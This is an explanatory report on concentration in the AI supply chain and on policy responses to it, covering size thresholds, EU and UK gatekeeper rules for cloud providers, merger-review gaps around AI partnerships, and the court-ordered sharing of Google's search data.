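# Rules against concentration in AI: size thresholds, separation of compute from models, and citizen ownership

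## The AI supply chain and three ways to limit control of it

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on a chain of inputs that begins with electricity and runs through chips, cloud computing, data and models to the applications people use. A few companies hold large shares of several of these layers, and governments, economists and campaigners disagree about whether that calls for new rules. Most of the proposed rules are of three types. Size thresholds place extra duties on companies above a set size. Unbundling separates the activities of a company that owns several layers. Citizen ownership gives the public a stake through state funds, pensions or co-operatives. All three have long been used in other fields, such as banking, electricity grids and oil revenue, but most of the AI versions date from 2025 and 2026.

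### The layers and who holds them

The first layer of the AI supply chain is electricity. A large data centre, the building that houses the computers, can draw hundreds of megawatts. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the computing capacity of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. That is enough to power roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Power markets are regional, so a world market share for this layer would mean little.

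The electricity powers chips specialised for the arithmetic of AI. Their processing power, or compute, is used for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Nvidia, an American chip designer, supplies about three-fifths of the world's AI compute, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Epoch AI puts the share at over 60 percent, with Google and Amazon making much of the rest. Nvidia's share of new shipments was slightly higher in the last quarter of 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts it at 65.5 percent of the total for five makers, or 2.96 million "H100 equivalents", meaning the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same peak speed. Google followed with 976,000, then AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and the Chinese company Huawei with 132,000.

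Nvidia's hold appears to be loosening. The Information reported in November 2026 that smaller rivals such as AMD had begun to win over Nvidia's customers even before Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive (*AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*). Google now sells complete systems built around its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Its cloud chief called these sales "a meaningful contributor" to revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*).

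Many AI developers rent their compute from cloud companies. The largest of these, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are known as hyperscalers. Customers worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 percent more than a year earlier. Amazon received 26 percent of that spending, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas 2026).

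Those shares cover all kinds of cloud computing. Ownership of AI chips alone looks more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* shows that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone held about a quarter of the world total, most of it in TPUs.

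No comparable statistics exist for data. Anyone can collect public web pages, but only a search engine's owner has the record of what its users typed and clicked.

The most capable general-purpose AI models are called frontier models. The compute a developer uses is a rough proxy for its size, though it measures neither sales nor users. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, compared with 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The error ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI. All five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI only 10 to 15 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. No developer stands out as Nvidia does in chips.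 But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon.

Applications are the last layer: search engines, office software, coding tools, phones.

Google operates from one end of this chain to the other. It has an electricity company, designs TPUs, runs the third-largest cloud, trains the Gemini models and uses AI in its search engine, maps and advertising. Microsoft comes close. It also has an energy company, designs some of its own chips, runs the second-largest cloud, operates its own models and controls Office, Outlook and GitHub, where customers use AI, according to Asad Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* in Issues in Science and Technology. Economists call owning two or more layers vertical integration. Investments also link the companies.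 Microsoft is one of the largest investors in OpenAI, all three hyperscalers are significant investors in Anthropic, and Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips.

Critics of vertical integration fear foreclosure, in which a company that sells an input to its rivals denies it to them or supplies it on worse terms. A cloud owner that ran short of chips and served its own model team first would be foreclosing rivals, whatever its motive.

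### Measuring concentration

The usual yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Take each company's percentage share of a market, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while ten equal companies score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. When companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount.

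Here is the sum for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, using the shares that Haranas reports.

| Company | Share (%) | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19 | 361 |
| Google | 16 | 256 |
| Oracle and Alibaba | 4 each | 32 |
| SpaceX | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | 2 each | 12 |
| Twelve others | about 1 each | 12 |
| **Total** | **90** | **1,358** |

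Smaller companies hold the remaining 10 percent and add at most 10 points if none of them exceeds 1 percent. The cloud total is roughly 1,360, about what seven equal companies would score. The same calculation for the chip shipments in Voronoi gives about 4,800, close to the score for two equal companies. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, a threshold that chips far exceed and cloud falls below.

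This result is awkward for people who want to regulate the cloud, but they have reasonable replies. A worldwide count treats China Telecom and Amazon as competitors, although a hospital in Ohio, for example, is unlikely to choose between them. Meyers and Bourreau (2025) also observe in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* that the hyperscalers appear to win an even higher proportion of AI developers' business than of ordinary customers'. Most importantly for what follows, the index covers one layer at a time. Google's 16 percent of cloud and 22 percent of chip shipments are counted separately, so the index doesn't show that one company holds both. The cloud table also lists Anthropic as a competitor of Google and Amazon, although they are its investors and its main suppliers of compute.

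### The dispute over whether AI is concentrated

The standard worry is higher prices. In cloud computing, much of the complaint is about the cost of leaving a provider. Ramzanali writes in Issues in Science and Technology that regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia have documented opaque pricing and "egress fees", which cloud companies charge customers for moving data out. He also worries about innovation, because if the owners of the infrastructure can pick winners among AI applications, some uses may be abandoned before anyone has properly tried them. The largest companies' lead could also reinforce itself, since they can afford training runs that rivals cannot match, offer the resulting models cheaply or free, and use data from the people they attract to improve the next model.

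Dependence on cloud companies is a separate concern. In late October 2025, a human error at Amazon's cloud took down WhatsApp, Signal and Reddit and shut some people out of their bank accounts. Microsoft's cloud failed the same month, taking down the websites of Alaska Airlines and Costco. AI developers also depend on the cloud financially, because they need ever more compute, and the cloud owners get paid whichever model wins. The owners are rich enough to absorb short-term losses in the meantime, as AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues at length.

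The political concern is about size itself. In *AI’s railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman warns that giving the hyperscalers so much power could revive the tainted democracy of the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth century, when American railroad and oil magnates bought influence in legislatures. Market-share statistics cannot settle this concern, because a company can face stiff competition for customers and still be rich enough to sway a government.

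Meyers and Bourreau made the most careful case on the other side in June 2025 for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include both regulators and the companies they oversee. They distinguished static measures of competition, such as market shares and profit margins, from dynamic ones, such as investment, invention and the entry of new companies. AI models looked competitive to them even on the static measures, since there were many developers of different kinds and investors were willing to fund them. Models looked more competitive still on the dynamic measures, because barriers to entry were falling. This was in large part due to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. A newcomer can adapt such a model and avoid the huge cost of building one. Meyers and Bourreau also expected work to shift from giant training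 runs towards inference and fine-tuning (extra training that fits an existing model to a special task), which would leave more room for cloud companies without enormous data centres. They judged the hyperscalers' influence to be positive on balance, because these companies had lowered barriers for AI developers and there was limited evidence that they had unduly constrained the developers' choices.

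Amazon, Microsoft and the French and Belgian telecoms regulators supported the project, so readers may want to discount its findings somewhat. The paper is not one-sided, however. It identifies possible chokepoints, including certain datasets and a user's own history with a service, and notes that small models increasingly depend on large ones and that companies with open platforms today may close them later. According to a PYMNTS summary of his work, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, thinks the closing has already begun. He sees the big technology companies repeating an old pattern of using openness to grow and then shutting others out.

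Jamison (2026) is more confident than CERRE. *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* calls the story of a few dominant firms stifling innovation "mostly wrong". Optimists can point to the price of using a model of a given ability, which has fallen steeply since 2023. They can also point to China, where laboratories such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish strong open-weight models even though Chinese companies own little of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that they owned about 5 percent of it at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad.

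Events since June 2025 support both camps. SpaceX and Anthropic entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud companies for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, so there was room for newcomers. Yet the combined share of the three largest barely moved over the year, from 62 to 61 percent, although Google gained three points and Amazon lost three. In AI compute, the five largest owners increased their share by eight points in under two years, which counts against the optimists. At present, "competitive" describes the model layer fairly well and chips badly. Whether it describes cloud computing depends on which customers one counts.

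### What a bust would do

Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many of the newcomers "will find profitability a huge challenge" and that "there will be consolidation". Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those of the railroads could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, about a quarter of American track went into receivership, and bankers led by J. P. Morgan combined many of the failed railroads into a few large systems.

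Suppose, for illustration, that after a crash Amazon bought Anthropic, Microsoft bought CoreWeave and Google bought SpaceX's cloud business, and all three buyers kept the customers they acquired. Under the 2*ab* rule, the cloud index would rise by 104, 76 and 96 points, from 1,358 to 1,634. Three of the most important challengers would be gone, but the index would still be below the 1,800 threshold. Merger law is also most permissive in a slump. American courts recognise a "failing firm" defence, which can save an otherwise unlawful merger if the target is about to collapse and has no less harmful buyer.

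A bust would hurt the hyperscalers too. Amazon, for example, gets 66 percent of its profits from its cloud business. But Wheeler's argument requires only that they suffer less than companies that depend on investors' money, which seems likely. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* reaches a similar view of consolidation through different reasoning, but adds that open-weight models could remain useful after an AI crash, much as past infrastructure booms left behind cheap track or cable for others to use. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it when its developer fails.

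### Why some want rules in advance

Being large is legal in both the United States and the European Union. To stop a dominant company, antitrust authorities must generally define a market, show that the company has power in it, and prove that it abused or unlawfully protected that power. A remedy comes only after that, and the company can appeal. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and the court ordered remedies in September 2025. Baer and Wheeler (2026) conclude in *Too little, too late* that slow enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets. Bill Baer once ran the Justice Department's antitrust division.

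A rule set in advance removes most of the need to prove harm in each case, but a general ban on vertical integration would stop useful cases along with harmful ones. Vertical integration sometimes lowers costs and spreads a new technology faster. For this reason, Meyers and Bourreau prefer to judge practices case by case and to aim any regulation at specific, well-evidenced problems. They concede that waiting is risky. In some older digital markets, competition authorities decided that they had acted too late and that one or two companies had become permanently dominant.

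### Thresholds, unbundling and citizen ownership

A size threshold is a level of some measure, such as revenue, number of users, market value or training compute, above which a rule applies. The EU's Digital Markets Act uses thresholds to place special duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. A threshold is quick to apply and spares small companies the burden, but the right one is hard to choose. A threshold of 10 percent of cloud revenue would cover Amazon, Microsoft and Google but not Meta, which is among the five largest owners of AI compute but has no major cloud business. Using compute ownership instead would bring in Meta but leave out OpenAI, which rents its compute.

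Unbundling is any forced division of an integrated company's activities. In its mildest form, the company keeps separate accounts for each layer so that regulators can see whether it favours itself. Stricter versions require separate management or a separate legal entity. The strictest, structural separation, bars one owner from holding both activities. Ramzanali proposes this for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which would have to sell their cloud businesses. Economists have written extensively about whether the gains from such a separation would outweigh the lost efficiencies. The main alternative is a neutrality rule, which leaves ownership unchanged but requires the company to serve all customers, including rivals, on equal terms. Someone then has to keep checking that the company complies.

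Citizen ownership is meant to limit control by changing who owns the companies. A public wealth fund, also called a sovereign wealth fund, invests on behalf of a state and passes the returns to citizens or the public budget. Pension funds already hold shares for millions of workers, often in several competing companies. Economists call this overlap common ownership, and some suspect that it weakens competition. A co-operative belongs to its members, who usually have one vote each however much they have invested.

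Ownership can bring income, through dividends and rising share prices, and control, through votes on directors and major decisions. An owner can easily have one without much of the other. For example, a public fund that owns 5 percent of a company paying out $10 billion a year would receive $500 million, but its 5 percent of the votes would be too few to win if the other owners voted together. If the fund's shares were non-voting, it would receive the same income and have no control. If the founders held special shares with ten votes each, as they do at Google's parent company Alphabet, the fund's ordinary voting shares would carry less than 5 percent of the votes. A government can also have control with hardly any income, through a "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions. A public stake that brings only income does not reduce the company's market power. It may even give the treasury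 a reason to protect that power, because higher profits would mean larger payments to citizens.

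## European size thresholds for cloud and AI companies

The EU's Digital Markets Act has applied since May 2023. It covers ten kinds of digital service, called "core platform services", including search engines, social networks, virtual assistants and cloud computing. A company becomes a gatekeeper for particular services on this list. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act, named the first cloud gatekeepers, Amazon and Microsoft. Neither company's cloud had met the Act's user thresholds, so the Commission had to use a slower process that relies on judgement.

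### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), a gatekeeper must meet three conditions. It has a significant impact on the EU's internal market, it provides a core platform service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users, and it holds an entrenched and durable position or foreseeably soon will. Lawyers could argue over such phrases for years, so the law attaches figures to them. The Commission presumes that a company meets all three conditions if it passes these tests:

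1. **Size.** The company had a turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It must also offer the same service in at least three member states.
2. **Users.** In the last financial year the service had at least 45 million monthly active end users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and at least 10,000 active business users over the year.
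3. **Duration.** The service reached both user figures in each of the last three financial years.

The size test applies to the whole corporate group, while the user tests apply to a single service. Market value is counted worldwide, so a company can meet the size test even if it earns little in Europe. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, argued before the EU's General Court that its value came mainly from China and that its low EU turnover showed it had little impact on the European market. The court rejected the argument in July 2024.

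A company that passes every test has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The duties begin six months after designation.

When it notifies, the company can try to rebut the presumption by showing that, exceptionally, its service fails one of the three conditions despite meeting the thresholds. The Commission can dismiss weak arguments within the 45 days, and opens a full investigation only if the arguments "manifestly call into question" the presumption. After Apple Maps and Apple's advertising service passed the thresholds, Apple argued in its November 2025 rebuttal that neither was an important gateway. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), its first official assessment of the Act, lists 23 designated services belonging to seven gatekeepers, and neither of these two Apple services is among them.

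Article 3(8) covers the opposite case, in which a company does not meet the thresholds but the Commission still thinks it is a gatekeeper. No presumption applies, so the Commission has to open a market investigation and establish each of the three conditions itself. It can consider the company's size and user numbers, network effects, advantages from data, the cost of switching to a rival, vertical integration and foreseeable developments. The Commission used this provision in April 2024 for iPadOS, the software on Apple's tablets, which had far more than 10,000 business users but slightly too few end users to meet the threshold.

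### Counting the users of a cloud

Amazon easily passes the size test because its shops and advertising count along with its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The user test is more difficult.

An annex to the Act explains how to count end users for each type of service. For a search engine, an end user is anyone who makes a query during the month. For a cloud, it is anyone who "engaged with" the provider's cloud services during the month in return for some kind of payment. Suppose a bank runs its app on AWS and has six million customers. They use Amazon's computers whenever they check a balance, but they have no account with Amazon and pay it nothing. Depending on how one reads the annex, the bank might add one end user (itself), a few hundred (the engineers who log in to AWS) or six million (its customers) to Amazon's count.

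On the narrow reading, no cloud company could reach the threshold of 45 million. The EU has just over 30 million businesses, so even a provider that served all of them would fall short if each counted once.

The count of business users includes only businesses that themselves provide cloud computing services from the provider's infrastructure. A company that sells online payroll software hosted on AWS would qualify, but the bank apparently would not, since it sells banking services. *Clouded Judgment*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), reports that AWS and Microsoft's cloud, Azure, satisfy neither user threshold. This way of counting may be the reason, since both surely have more than 10,000 European customers in the everyday sense.

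| Test | Figure in the Act | Amazon's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Size | €7.5 billion EU turnover for three years, or €75 billion market value | Passes, through Amazon as a whole |
| End users | 45 million a month | Fails |
| Business users | 10,000 a year | Fails, according to ICLE |
| Duration | Both user figures for three years | Fails |

Cloud providers do most of their business through contracts with large organisations, which makes individual users hard to count (Kirkwood 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*). Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of a cloud company's power. Sellers need Amazon's marketplace because millions of shoppers use it, but a hospital that has built its records system around one cloud's proprietary database stays because leaving would be slow and expensive, which would be true even if the cloud had no other customers.

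### The investigations of Amazon and Microsoft

The Commission opened three investigations on 18 November 2025. Two concerned AWS and Azure, and the third concerned whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing. The Dutch competition authority worked on all three in a joint team.

The Commission told Amazon and Microsoft in June 2026 that it was leaning towards designation. It cited their turnover, investment and customers' switching costs, as well as the role of AI. The two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", according to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), and AWS and Azure seemed to be keeping much of the extra demand that AI brought. This is close to the worry about vertical integration, that a customer who wants a particular model may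 end up with the cloud that comes with it.

The final decisions came on 8 December. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* states that AWS and Azure are the EU's two largest clouds, that countless businesses depend on them to serve consumers, that they have led the market for nearly two decades, and that proprietary features make them hard to leave. The companies have until June 2027 to comply, and fines for breaking the rules can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover. The process took 385 days, whereas a company that meets the numerical thresholds must be designated within 45 working days of a complete notification.

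Europe clearly depends on American clouds. Kirkwood reports that European providers held only 15 percent of their home market in 2024, and that a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 disrupted healthcare, schools and policing. But the Act's "gateway" condition describes something slightly different from dependence, and ICLE accuses the Commission of confusing gatekeeping with size. The objection has some merit. Apple's App Store stands between developers and their customers, and Apple decides which apps those customers can find there. Amazon may host a travel agency's website, but the agency finds its own customers and Amazon has no say in what they see. However, the EU's legislators listed cloud computing as a core platform service and defined its users, so they must have believed that a cloud could be a gateway.

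EU judges will probably settle the point, since Amazon plans to challenge its designation (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). In June the company complained to Foo of overlap with another EU law, the Data Act (*EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules*). The complaint is fair on switching, because the Data Act has no gatekeeper threshold, requires cloud providers generally to help customers leave, and from January 2027 bans switching charges. The Act does much less to stop a cloud owner from favouring its own software.

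Microsoft complains that the Commission ignored "the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini". Google's cloud business is smaller than Amazon's or Microsoft's but has been gaining ground, and Google is more vertically integrated than either company. For now, Google is exempt from rules that limit what its two larger rivals can do with their clouds. The exemption may be short, because the Commission must check at least once a year whether more companies qualify, and a company can qualify if it is foreseeable that its position will become entrenched.

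It is unclear how much effect the designations will have. Kirkwood identifies two duties that fit cloud computing well. A gatekeeper may not restrict users' ability to switch between software services that they reach through its platform, and it must let users move their data out continuously and in real time. Legislators wrote few of the other duties with cloud computing in mind. The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) reports that the investigation into that problem is still open. The law firm Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act* notes that it could end in a delegated act. The Commission would then update the duties itself, and the Parliament or the Council of member states would have two months to object.

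### What the 2026 review means for AI services

Generative AI is not among the ten core platform services. The Act became law in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many respondents to the European Commission's consultation wanted AI added, but the Commission decided in April 2026 that the Act was "fit for purpose" and proposed no amendment. It also left the designation tests unchanged, according to its *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers about the decision.

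That leaves two ways for the Act to apply to an AI product. If a gatekeeper builds AI into a service the Commission has already designated, such as Google Search, the existing duties apply. The Commission has discussed with gatekeepers how the ban on combining personal data without consent affects model training. In January 2026, it also opened proceedings on rival AI services' access to Google's Android phone software and to its search data.

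A stand-alone chatbot has to fit one of the existing categories. The most likely is "virtual assistant", which the Act defines as software that processes requests or questions and, based on them, provides access to other services or controls connected devices. A chatbot that books a train or edits a file in someone's online storage fits this definition well, but one that only answers questions fits it badly. The Commission has promised to assess whether some AI services belong in the category.

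Even then, the user thresholds could delay designation. OpenAI said ChatGPT's search feature averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025, and 120.4 million in the following six months. On those figures, it first reached 45 million in 2025, so it could not complete three years above the threshold until the end of 2027. Figures for ChatGPT as a whole would be higher and might bring the date forward. The business-user test would be another obstacle, since it counts the developers who make their software available through the assistant. The Commission could designate ChatGPT sooner by the qualitative route, but that would require another long investigation.

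Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act cloud services and AI in focus* describes three views on AI among respondents to the consultation. Some wanted firm enforcement of the existing rules, some wanted to extend the Act, and others thought AI was competitive enough to leave alone. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, called the review a missed opportunity on cloud and AI.

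The argument for waiting is that there was little evidence, since gatekeepers had been under the duties for only two years. By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven proceedings for non-compliance, fined Apple and Meta, closed one case without finding a breach and still had four open. It could point to modest successes, such as rival app stores on iPhones and more than 40 companies using the new data-transfer tools. But the market moves faster than the three-year review cycle. When Meta barred other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp, which was already a designated service, the Commission challenged the ban under ordinary competition law.

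### The British alternative

Numerical thresholds matter less in the United Kingdom. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity only if its group's turnover exceeds £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. Exceeding either figure creates no presumption that the company qualifies, and the Act sets no threshold for user numbers.

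The remaining tests are matters of judgement for the CMA, which must find that the company has substantial and entrenched market power in the activity, looking at least five years ahead, and a position of strategic significance. Either scale or the number of other businesses that rely on the service can establish that significance. An investigation normally lasts up to nine months, and a designation lasts five years. The CMA then writes conduct requirements for that company, whereas the EU applies a standard list. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in search, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search designation covers Google's AI-generated answers but not the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review.

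These tests suit cloud computing better than the EU's user counts because they directly assess market power and dependence. The UK also began earlier, when its communications regulator, Ofcom, referred the cloud market to the CMA in October 2023. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry group concluded that AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider in a year. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms harmed competition by making some of its software more expensive to run on rival clouds. The group recommended that the CMA prioritize strategic market status investigations of both companies.

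The recommendation was not binding, however, and the CMA had not begun either of the recommended investigations when the Commission opened its own cloud investigations four months later. The CMA has since announced an investigation into Microsoft, and Slaughter and May describe cloud as still central to its approach. A regulator with this much discretion can delay, and a government can encourage it to do so. In January 2025, ministers who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. A numerical threshold is cruder, but it obliges the regulator to act once a company crosses it.

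### Choosing and keeping a threshold

A threshold uses something countable as a proxy for what worries lawmakers, and the cloud cases show that a proxy that works for one industry can fail in another. The number of users was a sensible measure for social networks and app stores. For cloud computing, the share of European customers' spending would be better, but using it would require first defining the market, a slow step that thresholds are meant to avoid. Training compute, used in a bill by US senator Bernie Sanders, is more closely related to what a model can do but only loosely related to market power.

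Money thresholds also go out of date. In the United States, companies must report mergers above a certain value to the government before completing them, and the authorities adjust that value every year in line with the size of the economy. It has risen from $50 million in the early 2000s to more than $125 million. The EU's €7.5 billion threshold is not adjusted this way. The Commission can revise the method of counting, but changing the figures takes new legislation. If a cloud company with €2 billion of EU turnover grew by 55 percent a year, the world market's recent rate, it would pass the threshold in the fourth year without gaining any market share. A rule meant for a few very large companies could gradually cover mid-sized ones. Indexing the threshold to inflation would barely slow this down. Indexing it to the size of the market would slow it more, but a company could then grow enormously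 without ever coming under the rule.

Companies also adjust to stay below thresholds. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of French companies with 49. The Digital Markets Act forbids companies to split up a service to avoid its thresholds, but they can lawfully stay below them in other ways. The Commission designated Facebook Marketplace under the Act in 2023. Meta then took steps to limit selling by businesses there, and the number of business users fell below 10,000. The Commission removed the designation in April 2025. This can be seen as evasion or as the rule working as intended, since a site where individuals sell second-hand goods is hardly a gateway for business.

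Companies have an incentive to stay small because their costs jump at the threshold. For example, a company might make 10 cents of profit on each euro of turnover, become a gatekeeper at exactly €7.5 billion, and then have to spend €100 million a year on compliance. At €7.6 billion, it would earn an extra €10 million, but compliance would cost €100 million. It would have to reach €8.5 billion to break even, so unless it expected to grow well past that, it would do better to stop at €7.4 billion. Lawmakers can soften the jump by phasing in duties, starting with record-keeping and adding the costlier duties later.

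For the Digital Markets Act, this danger seems small. A company has to meet several tests at once to be covered, and no board would keep its company's market value below €75 billion to avoid paperwork. The Commission also stresses in its review that companies below the thresholds bear no compliance costs, which helps small rivals. The danger grows as thresholds fall. A duty that began at €100 million of revenue would catch AI start-ups in their second or third year, while the largest companies already have departments to handle it.

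### Partnerships that fall outside merger review

Under EU merger control, the Commission can normally review a deal only if someone gains lasting control of a business and the companies are large enough. The main size test requires the companies to have a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million in the EU. A deal can therefore fall outside review if it involves a young AI company that is worth billions but has less than €250 million of sales in Europe, or if a large investor gains a great deal of influence without formal control.

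From 2019 Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, supplied it with compute and received rights to use its models, but did not buy the company. The Commission concluded in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, so there was no merger to review. British law sets a lower threshold, "material influence", which the CMA thought Microsoft had probably met in 2019. The CMA could still have intervened if Microsoft had later moved from influence to control. After 15 months it decided that this had not happened, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for compute, and it closed the case in March 2025.

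In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of Inflection, an American chatbot developer, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its staff. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Inflection carried on as a separate company. The Commission considered the deal a merger in substance, but Inflection's European sales were too small to trigger an EU review. Seven member states asked the Commission to take the case anyway. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that countries cannot refer deals they have no power to review themselves.

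Germany has a threshold for such cases, based on the price of the deal. Microsoft's payment exceeded the required €400 million, but the German authority still could not act because Inflection had done too little business in Germany. The CMA had jurisdiction because it treated Inflection's team and know-how as a business that had changed hands. It was the only European authority to examine the deal's effects, and it cleared the deal that same September because it found Inflection to be a weak competitor.

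That is somewhat reassuring about Inflection, but less so about the general practice of hiring a rival's team and licensing its technology, because small deals can add up when nobody has to report them. In 2001 the United States raised its reporting threshold from about $10 million to $50 million. The economist Thomas Wollmann found that mergers between competitors then increased among the newly exempt deals.

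Some countries now let their authorities call in deals below the usual thresholds. In 2024 Italy used such a power to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai to the Commission, which approved it. Run:ai is an Israeli maker of software for managing AI chips. Gatekeepers must tell the Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector, however small, but this duty covers only deals that transfer control, and it gives the Commission no extra power to stop them. An investment like Microsoft's in OpenAI, with a minority stake and a long cloud contract, can still escape both the call-in powers and the duty to notify. The Commission can also consider such deals when it decides whether to designate a cloud as a gatekeeper. In June 2026 it counted Amazon's and Microsoft's AI partnerships as evidence that their clouds are gatekeepers.

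## Sharing Google's search data instead of breaking up the company

Merger control could not have stopped Google from gathering its most valuable data, because Google got it by running a search engine, not by buying another company. But American antitrust law also covers monopolies that don't involve a merger. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising through exclusive contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The Justice Department wanted a partial break-up, but Mehta instead ordered Google to share data with its rivals, and AI companies can apply for it too.

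### The data feedback loop

Every search leaves a record of what someone typed and clicked. If most people skip the first link and choose the third, the engine can move the third one up. Better results bring in more users, and their searches improve the results again. More users also attract more advertisers, whose payments Google can spend on engineering and on remaining the default search engine, which brings in still more users. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Mehta describes this loop as a "flywheel" that entrenched Google's monopoly.

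Google receives about 90 percent of search queries and Microsoft's Bing 6 percent. Google collects as much click and query data in 13 months as Bing does in 17 years, according to *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre. Google therefore collects this data about 16 times as fast.

How much that helps depends on the query. Suppose 30 percent of the people who see a certain link click on it, and each engine estimates that share from the number of views, *n*, in its records. The typical error is:

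√(0.3 × 0.7 / *n*)

For a common query, Bing might have a million views and Google 16 million. Both errors are then below 0.1 percentage points, and Google's extra data adds almost nothing. For a rare query with 100 views on Bing and 1,600 on Google, the errors are 4.6 and 1.1 points, which could easily put the wrong link on top. Many queries never reach Bing. An expert for the government found that 93 percent of the queries in a sample had appeared only on Google and about 5 percent only on Bing.

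AI assistants need search because a model's training data ends at some date. To answer a question about yesterday's election, an assistant sends a query to a search engine, reads the top pages and writes its answer from them, a technique called grounding. The assistant's developer therefore needs its own search engine or a supplier, and the best supplier may be a competitor. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, testified in 2025 that OpenAI had asked Google for access to its search technology and Google had refused.

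### What the Justice Department wanted

The department and the states that sued alongside it asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome web browser and possibly, later, its Android phone system. They also wanted him to ban payments for default placement and require screens where users would choose a search engine. Their first proposal would have forced Google to sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, but by March 2025 they were asking only for advance notice of new ones.

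In September 2025 Mehta refused to order the Chrome sale, the contingent Android sale, the payment ban or the choice screens. The California Lawyers Association explains that he applied a stricter test of causation to a forced sale, and that the plaintiffs failed it because Google's quality had also helped to keep it dominant. Digiday's *Google won’t have to sell Chrome, after ruling in search antitrust trial* reports that he wrote that they had "overreached". He feared that a payment ban would hurt the companies Google pays, such as Apple and Mozilla. Google may keep paying, but it can no longer demand exclusivity, and each default contract must end within a year. *Google Search Remedies* quotes Mehta acknowledging that rivals would still have to outbid Google for distribution, which "heightened" their need for its data.

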